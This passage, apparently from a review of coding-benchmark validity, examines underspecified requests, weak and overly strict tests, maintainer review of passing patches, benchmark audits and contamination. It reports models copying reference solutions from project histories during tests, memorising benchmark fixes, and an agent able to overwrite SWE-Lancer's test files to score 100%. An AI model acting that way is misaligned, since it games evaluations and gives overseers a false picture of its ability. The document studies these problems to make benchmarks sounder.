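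The desired behaviour is harder to work out from the code. If a customer says the trend line stops too early, the developer might want `moving_average` to return 3, 5 and 7 for the values 2, 4, 6, 8 with a window of two. The customer, however, might expect one point per value, with the final average based on the 8 alone. Both readings are reasonable, but the tests accept only one.

Some of the 8-point loss may therefore come from tests that check behaviour the reduced request doesn't mention. Each SWE-bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements describing the behaviour its tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the task description before dividing the description into parts, so removing the desired behaviour probably removed some of the information a model needed to pass. Separate results for SWE-bench Verified, which has no such list, would show how much this contributed.

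The 6.4-point fall is probably larger than it would be across the two full benchmarks, because the chosen tasks had more information to lose than most. Only 302 of the 1,229 original descriptions contained every category, and Kim and colleagues completed another 101 by adding environment details. About a quarter of the benchmarks' bug reports don't state the desired behaviour, so removing detail from them should cause a smaller fall.

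The study also left out the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A stronger model might be better at inferring what a user wants, but no model can reliably tell which of two equally sensible readings of a request the user intended.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already tried a similar approach at Microsoft in *Saving SWE-Bench*, which used patterns from real developers' messages to rewrite benchmark issues as user-style requests. As Kim and colleagues point out, these rewrites changed several properties of a request at once. The resulting change in score therefore measures only their combined effect.

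Estimates from the two methods needn't agree, even for the same model. A rewrite that removes only the steps to reproduce might barely affect the score, while an equally short one that removes only the desired behaviour might lower it by several points. The estimate depends on what the rewriting removes and how often real users leave the same things out.

Studies can also express the same gap in different ways. In Kim and colleagues' study, the score fell from 46.8% to 40.4% on the barer requests. That is a fall of 6.4 percentage points, or about 14% of the original score, and it means the original score overstated performance on the barer requests by about 16%. A percentage from one study can't be compared with a point difference from another until both are converted to the same measure.

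### Classes from real projects

Requests also differ in how much work they cover. Many older benchmarks consist of requests for a single function, while programmers often need a class, which groups several related functions with the data they share. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) compared ClassEval, a benchmark of 100 Python classes that researchers had written by hand, with 400 Python classes from real GitHub projects. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, the outline of each class, with its method names and any descriptions, and had them fill in the code.

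The models passed 84–89% of the tests on the handwritten classes but only 25–34% on the real ones. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap. Half of the real classes came from projects created after the models' training data ended, and the models did about equally well on both halves.

The gap is still a poor estimate of how much harder real work is, because the models weren't given the rest of each project. For example, one of the real classes works out which part of a website a visitor has requested. Its first method is described as returning the domain used for this purpose, and the original code calls `get_domain()`, a function defined outside the class. Nothing in the outline given to the models shows that this function exists, but a programmer or an agent with access to the files could look it up.

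Rahman and colleagues tried to allow for this by separating classes that rely heavily on other code from those that don't, and the gap was almost as large in the second group. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't settle the matter, because every real class was tested without the rest of its project. The types of error also fit the missing-context explanation. On the handwritten classes, 72% of errors came from code that ran but gave a wrong result. On the real classes, the most common error, at 45–49%, was trying to use an attribute that an object didn't have.

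The tests may also check details that the outline never mentioned, because a program called Pynguin generated them from the original classes. They covered 59% of the real code's branches (the alternative paths through a program), compared with 93% for the handwritten classes. Adjusting for coverage reduced the gap only slightly, but coverage doesn't measure whether a test checks the right thing.

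In this experiment, real code in artificial surroundings probably made the models look worse than they would in ordinary use.

### Tasks that people had already given to AI

For *RealisticCodeBench*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" to find out what developers had used models for. They removed code that was trivial, repetitive or hard to test, which reduced more than 2,100 samples to 376. They then changed each task's requirements and inputs so that a model couldn't solve it by recalling the published code.

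One sample converted a database query with named placeholders, such as `$username`, into one with numbered placeholders. The new version lets the caller choose the symbol that marks a placeholder and also returns an additional result. Thirteen engineers judged whether developers would really use a model for each task, and rejected only four tasks.

GPT-4.1 solved 74.5% of the Python tasks on its first attempt. Four of the twelve models did much worse than expected from their scores on HumanEval, an older benchmark of short functions. CodeGeeX4, for example, scored 82.3% on HumanEval and 54.0% on the new Python tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that such models may have been trained too closely on problems like HumanEval's or have seen some of its answers. The new tasks are also harder, which could contribute to the gap.

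Choosing tasks this way favours tasks models could already do. If ChatGPT's answer was useless, the developer probably threw it away, and no comment recorded the attempt. The filter for testable code also removed anything that depended on outside data or on communication between a website and its server. Nearly all the remaining tasks ask for a single function.

The collection also reflects how people used an earlier generation of tools. Yu and colleagues justified the modest size of their tasks by arguing that developers avoided giving models complex work because the models usually failed. In the SWE-chat sessions, however, developers ask agents to change whole projects. A benchmark built from usage has to be updated as people learn what they can delegate, or its tasks will no longer match what users ask for.

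Some real changes also span several projects. *WideSWE* (2026) describes 120 tasks in which a single fix or feature requires coordinated changes to multiple repositories. The best of seven setups completed 42.5% of them. Agents sometimes overlooked a necessary change, and sometimes identified one but didn't finish it. An item limited to one repository can't reveal either problem, because its builder has already decided where the work belongs.

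### Requests that develop over a conversation

A developer who gives an agent a vague instruction can usually correct it later. For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues in projects the developers had worked on before. The developers resolved about half of the issues, and those who tackled an issue in steps succeeded more often than those who handed it over in a single request. They chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect the issues or the people. But it suggests that a single-request score could understate what a developer and an agent can achieve together.

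Even benchmarks based on real conversations may leave out the user. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns recorded coding sessions into items, but the agent is told that "there is no user to ask follow-up questions". The agent has to resolve any ambiguity itself, which makes the items easy to repeat and score but rules out asking for clarification, one of the main ways people deal with unclear requests.

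Other benchmarks use a language model to play the user. In *SWE-INTERACT*, by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, the simulated user begins with incomplete instructions, reveals more requirements as the work progresses, and inspects the agent's files and comments on them. An agent can fail by misunderstanding what the user wants or by handling a late change badly, neither of which can happen in an item that gives every requirement at the start.

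At work, the missing information may also be spread among several people and documents. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early attempt to reproduce this, placed agents in a simulated software company where they could message colleagues played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *SlackBench* (2026) scatters a project's history across chat channels, documents and code, some of it outdated or contradictory. Its tasks are questions about the project, so a good score shows that an agent can find and reconcile information, but not that it can then make the right change.

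Simulating people makes a benchmark artificial in a new way. A model playing a colleague may answer every message promptly and explain every requirement clearly. Real colleagues are sometimes away, contradict one another, or don't know what they want until they see a first version. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) cites research showing that even simulated users based on real user data can differ from real users in how they interact and in the failures that result. A benchmark with simulated colleagues would need its own comparison with real conversations before its scores could be used to estimate performance at work.

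### When a precise request is the right one

Benchmark builders have a good reason to make requests precise. When a model fails a vague task, it is hard to tell from the score whether it misunderstood the request or wrote faulty code. A complete request prevents most misunderstandings, so the score is a better measure of coding skill. Rahman and colleagues make a related argument for testing single classes. When an agent fails in a large project, it is hard to tell whether it couldn't find the relevant code or couldn't write the class.

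Precise requests also make scoring fairer. For example, some SWE-bench Pro tasks specify the names and inputs of new functions so that a good solution doesn't fail for using a different name.

Isolating coding skill helps researchers compare training methods or find out why a model fails. It also suits anyone whose agents will receive detailed specifications. Such requests aren't rare, since a third of the opening messages that Kim and colleagues started with were detailed plans written by Claude Code.

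A benchmark with fully specified requests is less suitable for choosing an assistant that will receive brief, informal ones. Suppose agent A correctly interprets 60% of brief requests and writes working code for 90% of those, while agent B correctly interprets 80% and writes working code for 80% of those. If every misunderstood request fails, A completes 54% of the requests and B completes 64%. But A would rank first on the benchmark, with 90% to B's 80%.

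A benchmark could test both whether an agent understands a request and whether it can build the software by scoring the two separately. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives agents 100 incomplete requests for new software and lets them ask for clarification. It then scores each agent on how well it can answer questions about the requirements and on the share of tasks in which its software passes every test. An agent that scores well on the first and badly on the second understood the requests but couldn't build the software.

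If an item leaves out information that the agent can't find in the code, its builder should either let the agent ask for it or accept any reasonable interpretation. For the trend line, that would mean letting the agent ask how many points the customer expects, or accepting both versions of the last average. Otherwise, the item partly measures whether the agent happens to guess the version the tests require.

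## Does passing the tests mean the work would be accepted?

Developers usually write tests to confirm that their own fix works. A benchmark uses those tests to judge fixes the developers never saw. The verdict can be wrong in two ways, even when the bug, project and request are all real.

### A wrong fix that passes and a correct fix that fails

Suppose an item asks a model to repair `moving_average`, whose loop should run over `range(len(values) - window + 1)`. The item has one test:

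```python
def test_last_average():
    assert moving_average([2, 4, 6, 8], 2) == [3, 5, 7]
```

A model changes the loop to `range(len(values) - 1)`. With a window of two, this gives the right number of steps, so the test passes. With a window of three, the function returns 4, 6 and a meaningless third value of about 4.7. The test is too weak, so the model gets credit for a fix that doesn't work.

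Now suppose that the developers moved the arithmetic into a new function when they fixed the bug, and tested that function instead:

```python
from trends import count_windows

def test_number_of_averages():
    assert count_windows([2, 4, 6, 8], 2) == 3
```

A model that only adds the missing `+ 1` has fixed `moving_average`, but the test stops with an error because `count_windows`, a function the request didn't mention, doesn't exist. The test is too strict, so the model gets no credit for a correct fix.

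Weak tests make models look better than they are, and strict tests make them look worse.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

The most direct check on test-based scoring is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and either accepted each patch or requested changes on GitHub. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

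The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 68% to allow for this. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that the maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23%. The maintainers turned down about 60% of the patches that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted share as roughly half.

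The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger figure may partly reflect a strict reviewer.

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each patch they rejected. The patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of its own, it broke unrelated code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Stronger tests could have caught many of the first two kinds of failure, but ordinary tests aren't meant to detect poor quality. The mix of reasons varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus had many more patches whose only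 fault was poor quality, mostly for issues where the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The review conditions were also unusual, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, the issues were years old, and some maintainers may have recognised the human patches. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

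The models in the study are old, but newer ones also score far below 100% when the grading covers more than tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches against weighted criteria for correctness and design. This approach began with criteria written by open-source maintainers. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The tasks are deliberately large and difficult, so it is unclear how much the stricter grading lowered these scores. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in showing that the problem isn't solved.

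### Strengthening the tests

Part of the gap METR found comes from patches that don't work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such patches on a larger scale by adding tests to SWE-bench Verified.

One of its items asks for a change to how Django starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. The new code has to pass the user's password through an environment variable, which must be text. Django's own fix converts the password to text first, but the test only uses a password that is already text. Twenty-five patches from leading agents left out the conversion and still passed. They would fail if a site's settings gave the password as a number.

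SWE-ABS uses GPT-5 to strengthen an item's tests in two stages. In the first stage, the model writes extra tests based on the issue, the reference solution and the original tests. It then rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the reference solution, such as the wording of an error message. An analysis program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests to run any of those lines that no test has run.

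The second stage adapts mutation testing. The model alters the reference solution in ways that should make it wrong but still let it pass the original tests. For `moving_average`, one such version might loop over `range(len(values) - 1)`. Three models then vote on whether each version is wrong or another correct fix. If a wrong version passes all the tests so far, SWE-ABS adds a test to catch it, such as one with a window of three. If a correct version fails, SWE-ABS loosens the test responsible.

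Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, and the next four lost between 12.0 and 15.6 points.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others, and only one to an off-by-one error.

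The size of the fall depends on whether the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 items and found 53 whose new tests still required details of the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 14.6-point average. Leaving out the new tests for those items instead gave an average fall of 11.2 points. Readers might also dispute some of the remaining tests. The PostgreSQL issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so reviewers might disagree about whether the new test is a reasonable check or an unstated requirement.

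Harder items don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues applied the same method to 150 items from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. They sampled only items that at least one agent had passed, so the fall across the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI looked for the opposite error. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

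The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one issue is a request for a diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, to read type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working fix without that function fails. SWE-bench's developers had tried to filter out items that depended on unstated names, but they missed this one.

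In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the request didn't describe. One item from SymPy, a mathematics library, comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with the same function. The prompt includes only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to items that o3 found difficult, though The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. If all the items OpenAI didn't audit are sound, the 59.4% amounts to about 82 items, or 16% of the 500. That is still higher than the 5–10% estimated for the whole benchmark by Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Denain's analysis. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

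OpenAI selected items that a model often failed, so the audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct fixes but poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones. Items with very weak tests are easy to pass and would rarely be among the 138 selected.

METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they considered valid. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be nearly one in five. Because the maintainers were judging whether they would merge a patch, one that fixed the issue but had poor style could fail both the tests and the review, and so wouldn't count as wrongly rejected.

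In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had the models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the request and tests for all 500 items in the benchmark and judge whether each item's tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. Both models judged that they would for 117 items (23%). On average, the top 30 agents resolved 31% of these items and 88% of the others.

One of the 117 is a Django issue about a date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. According to the issue, the field only has to stop crashing, but the test requires the code to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. A fix that returned the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

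A low success rate could just mean that the items are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the tests and reran 2,186 failed patches from the same agents. This time, 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those items passed. One loosened test for a flagged item would accept a wrong file path. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that were correct.

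### Contamination of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI also abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, which it began to suspect when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI's researchers had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the setting's name and the approximate Django version that introduced it, 4.1.

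To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each item for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution and could change its approach after each answer. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models could reproduce details of some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code that one fix changed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier `django__django-11099`, reproduced the fix to Django's username rule, including the line numbers.

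These examples prove that the models had memorised some items, but they don't show how much memorisation raised the scores. OpenAI did not report what share of the items was contaminated. A model that can recite a fix after persistent questioning may not use it when solving the item normally, and it may solve an easy item like the username rule without remembering the fix.

Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's authors, rejected the claim that public solutions make such benchmarks invalid. In a social media post, Press argued that scores start near 0%, which shows that models don't memorise the answers. This is good evidence about the first models tested, but weaker evidence about the models OpenAI examined, which were trained after the benchmark became famous.

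Contamination distorts results most when the tests are too strict. A model that remembers the pylint fix can supply the function name the tests require, `get_annotation`, and pass. A model that has never seen the fix has little reason to choose that name, so it fails even if it understands the bug equally well.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from larger changes in a wider range of software, and chose public code whose licences might discourage companies from training on it. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best models scored about 23% on its 731 public items. Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%.

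OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 items based on the requests, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 items (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each item and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation in July.

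Unlike the first audit, this one found errors in both directions. Many items had overly strict tests, or requests that omitted or contradicted what the tests required. Others had weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's items, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged items, so they would have missed any weak tests in items the filter didn't flag.

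Models can pass some broken items. If they failed all of them, the best possible score would be about 70%, but the best reported score is 80.3%. Even if the best model passed every sound item, the broken items it passed must make up between 8% and 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes. On other items, the model may have guessed an unstated detail or memorized it in training.

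The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual items in either audit. Outsiders therefore can't check the verdicts or recalculate old scores with the broken items excluded.

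### The reply from SWE-Bench Pro's builders

Scale AI responded in October by revising the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), who include one of the benchmark's original builders, largely accepted the criticism in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 of the 731 items and removed 89.

| Main defect | Items repaired or removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or software setup | 247 | Too low |
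| Unstated requirement | 141 | Too low |
| Request contradicts the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Weak tests | 34 | Too high |
| Request gives away the solution | 22 | Too high |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The 480 items make up 66% of the benchmark, but for 223 of them the only individual change was to the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. Some of those 223 probably gave correct verdicts before the change, so the share of items that were broken is probably lower than 66%.

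The tests for vuls, a security scanner, include an unstated requirement. When the scanner can't read an application's name, the tests require it to report "Sample" for a folder called `Sample.app`. The original request didn't say to remove the ending, and two agent setups reported "Sample.app". The tests for flipt, a feature-management program, were by contrast so weak that a cache that never stored anything could pass.

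On the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining items. Each item was solved by at least one of the strongest systems, and many of the earlier failures were evidently due to the items themselves. Dan and colleagues also blocked network access. With GitHub available, one leading model had copied reference solutions on 351 of the items it solved. When they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those items.

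Even with a score of 99.4%, some of the passing patches may be wrong. Dan and colleagues identified weak tests as the main defect in only 34 items, under 5% of the benchmark, and mostly removed those items without writing new tests for the rest. In their sample of SWE-Bench Pro, Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often as in SWE-bench Verified, where the new tests caught at least one wrong patch on half the items. If they are right, many weak tests remain in the revised version. The models may also have memorised some solutions, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

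### Why the two errors don't cancel out

It is tempting to think that if some tests are too weak and others too strict, the scores will come out about right. Here is an invented benchmark of 100 items on which two models produce exactly 12 errors of each kind. Model A is the better programmer, but Model B has seen many of the projects' fixes in training:

| Items | A: correct | A: passed | B: correct | B: passed |
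|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with sound tests | 45 | 45 | 39 | 39 |
| 20 with weak tests | 15 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| 20 with strict tests | 15 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| All 100 | 75 | 68 | 65 | 72 |

Every patch passes the weak tests, so 5 incorrect patches from Model A and 7 from Model B count as passes. The strict tests reject 12 of Model A's correct fixes because they don't use the expected names and messages. Model B has memorized these details, so none of its correct fixes are rejected. The two models' average score is 70, the same as their average number of correct fixes, but Model B scores higher than Model A despite having fewer correct fixes.

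Correcting only one of the errors would still leave the scores wrong. If the builders strengthened only the weak tests, Model A would score 63 and Model B 65, so Model B, the worse model, would still be ahead. If they loosened only the strict tests, the scores would be 80 and 72. The order would be right, but both scores would be too high.

The errors can also distort scores when neither model has an unfair advantage. Let *c* be the share of items that a model fixes correctly, *s* the share of correct fixes that the tests reject, and *w* the share of wrong fixes that they accept. Then

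score = *c* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*) × *w*

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct fixes and accept 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time scores 75%, because the errors cancel out. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 54%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a real difference of 50 points shrinks to 30. As models improve, they produce fewer wrong fixes for weak tests to accept and more correct ones for strict tests to reject, so a benchmark that at first overstates models' success rates can later understate them.

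For the same reason, the results for SWE-bench Verified can't simply be combined. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the top 30 agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. Counting every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise scores by a median of 9 points. Each study corrected one kind of error and left the other in place, so subtracting 9 from 14.6 doesn't show that the original scores were only about 6 points too high. The changes also affected agents to different degrees. All 30 changed places on the leaderboard under the stronger tests, and 28 of 30 did under the looser ones.

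## How should benchmark items be chosen and checked?

Audits like OpenAI's find faulty items only after people have relied on the scores. Several recent projects try to prevent such faults by taking items from recorded failures, checking items while building the benchmark, or publishing the check results alongside the scores.

### Tracing bugs to the change that introduced them

A code review benchmark needs changes that contain known bugs. Project records usually identify the change that fixed a bug, but the change that introduced it may be years older. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench by working backwards from the fixes. The benchmark has 1,000 public review tasks from 98 GitHub projects and 800 private ones from two very large code repositories at one company.

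Half of the public tasks contain bugs that a reviewer caught before the change was merged, so the reviewer's comment already points to the faulty version. The other half contain bugs that people found after the merge. For these, the researchers began with 195,075 merged pull requests whose titles or labels suggested a fix:

1. They kept the 57,725 that closed an issue with a reasonably full description.
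2. They sampled up to 200 per project, and a language model removed everything that wasn't a bug fix, leaving 10,784.
3. They looked up which earlier pull request had last touched the lines that each fix changed or deleted, which gave 8,846 matches.
4. They kept the 12 clearest matches per project, 1,168 in all, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the earlier change had really introduced the bug. This left 736.
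5. They dropped vague or mismatched issues, leaving 689, and later sampled 500 of these.

The fourth step matters because the last person to touch a line may only have tidied it. Claude rejected 37% of the matches, even though these were the clearest ones. Yang and colleagues then hand-checked 40 finished items from both halves and found that 37 were valid. Because the sample is small, the true share of valid items could be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

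The agent under test is given the project as it stood before the change, without any later history, and isn't told whether the change contains a bug. Three models vote on whether any of the agent's top five comments describes the known bug. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, an average of 71.9%.

The paper also reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. We can learn little about human reviewers from these figures, because they follow from the choice to include equal numbers of bugs that people caught and missed. The second figure is the average of 100% for the bugs people caught and 64.2% for the best agent on the bugs they missed. CRBugBench also has no changes known to be correct, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

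### Turning SWE-bench fixes into review tasks

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 first filtered the fixes. The researchers then traced the changed lines to earlier pull requests and kept only the fixes that led back to exactly one pull request. This reduced SWE-bench's 2,294 items to 584, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified to 174.

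The best of the nine review systems tested on the 174 items found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that measured only how useful the comments were would have missed this weakness.

The best systems scored far below the 71.9% on CRBugBench, but the reviewers were also weaker. Eight of the nine used older or smaller models that could not run code or use tools.

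Some items may also be impossible to solve. The paper describes Claude's filter as removing defects that nobody could infer from the code change, but the filter ran before the researchers had identified the change to review, so Claude had only the issue and the later fix. The published procedure also doesn't include a step like the one that rejected 37% of CRBugBench's matches. If a fifth of the items are matched to the wrong pull request, a perfect reviewer could find at most 80% of the defects.

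### Vulnerabilities from one company's records

Public collections of vulnerabilities contain few flaws specific to one company, such as gaps in an in-house access-control system. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) therefore uses confirmed vulnerabilities at Airbnb. Outside researchers reported some of these for a reward, security firms found others in simulated attacks, and Airbnb's engineers reported the rest.

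A confirmed vulnerability should be present in the code just before its fix and absent just after. A language model compared each report with both versions of the code, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. This produced 49 items in which an agent searches existing code. In a second set of 40 items, the agent reviews the change that introduced the vulnerability. A model proposed which change that was, and one of the researchers confirmed it.

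| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The ranking of the top two models depends on the task, but the samples are small. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on reviewing changes. GPT-5.5 also judged all the answers, including its own, and the researchers had not compared its judgments with human ones on a large scale.

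The reasons for some of the misses are visible in the agents' logs. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. When Sonnet 4.6 missed a vulnerability in existing code, it still reported five other problems on average. Both count as misses, although Opus 4.7 needs to look harder, while Sonnet 4.6 may have found other real problems.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

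Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned known mistakes in benchmarks for AI agents into a checklist with three parts:

- Task validity: an agent should succeed if and only if it has the skill in question. The checks include clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and running a known solution to prove that each task is possible.
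- Outcome validity: a pass should mean that the agent completed the task. For coding tasks, people should check the tests and measure how much of the code they cover.
- Reporting: the builders should state what the benchmark measures, how uncertain the scores are, and how known flaws affect them.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks.

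The checklist's value is clearest in CVE-Bench, where agents attack web applications. One type of attack uses the command `SLEEP` to make a database pause. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the word appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run, which inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. The checklist also led the team to a shortcut to a server that was supposed to be off limits, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

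Other builders now assess their own benchmarks against the checklist. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) lists the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. But the checklist mostly covers whether tasks and scoring work, so a benchmark made entirely of planted off-by-one errors could pass all ten of its task checks.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the items and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also give a separate score for that part.

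The same rule would apply to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for example, gave a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the items or how the company had vetted them.

Public benchmarks often lack even basic information. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) studied nine benchmarks that appeared in recent reports on leading models. Only two of the eight with enough documentation had an explicit statement of what they were meant to measure. The researchers could analyse the items in seven benchmarks, and only two of those included each item's difficulty.

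Audit trails are a reasonable proposal, but no evidence yet shows whether they would change which models people buy. They could also make contamination worse. If a trail lists the function names that strict tests require, future models may learn those names. Benchmark builders could publish a verdict on each item immediately and hold back such details until they retire the benchmark.

### A 200-item code review benchmark

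Suppose a company wants to know how well a model would review its pull requests. The benchmark builder takes 50 changes from the company's records that each introduced a bug, and prepares three versions of each: one with the real bug, one with a planted bug instead, and one with neither. The builder then adds 50 ordinary changes with no reported bugs, for a total of 200 items.

One change might add `moving_average` to the sales program. The real bug is the missing `+ 1`. The planted version restores the `+ 1` but divides each total by `len(values)` instead of `window`.

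Some steps in this design have more evidence behind them than others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Take real bugs from records | Some: a small hand check found most items valid |
| Remove leaked hints | Good: scores fell when builders closed leaks |
| Pair faulty code with correct code | Good: pairs expose models that flag nearly everything |
| Audit the oracle | Good: audits have overturned many verdicts |
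| Check realism with positive controls | Little: one large test, with models as judges |
| Score planted and real bugs separately | Some: difficulty differed in matched comparisons |
| Reweight to field frequencies | Mostly recommended: it can leave much of a gap unexplained |

The builder can follow CRBugBench in finding the 50 real bugs, taking half from review comments and half from later fixes. A person should confirm every bug, which is feasible for 50. If a reviewer caught the bug, the correct version of the change is easy to get because the author then revised the change. If the bug was found later, someone has to work the fix into the old change by hand.

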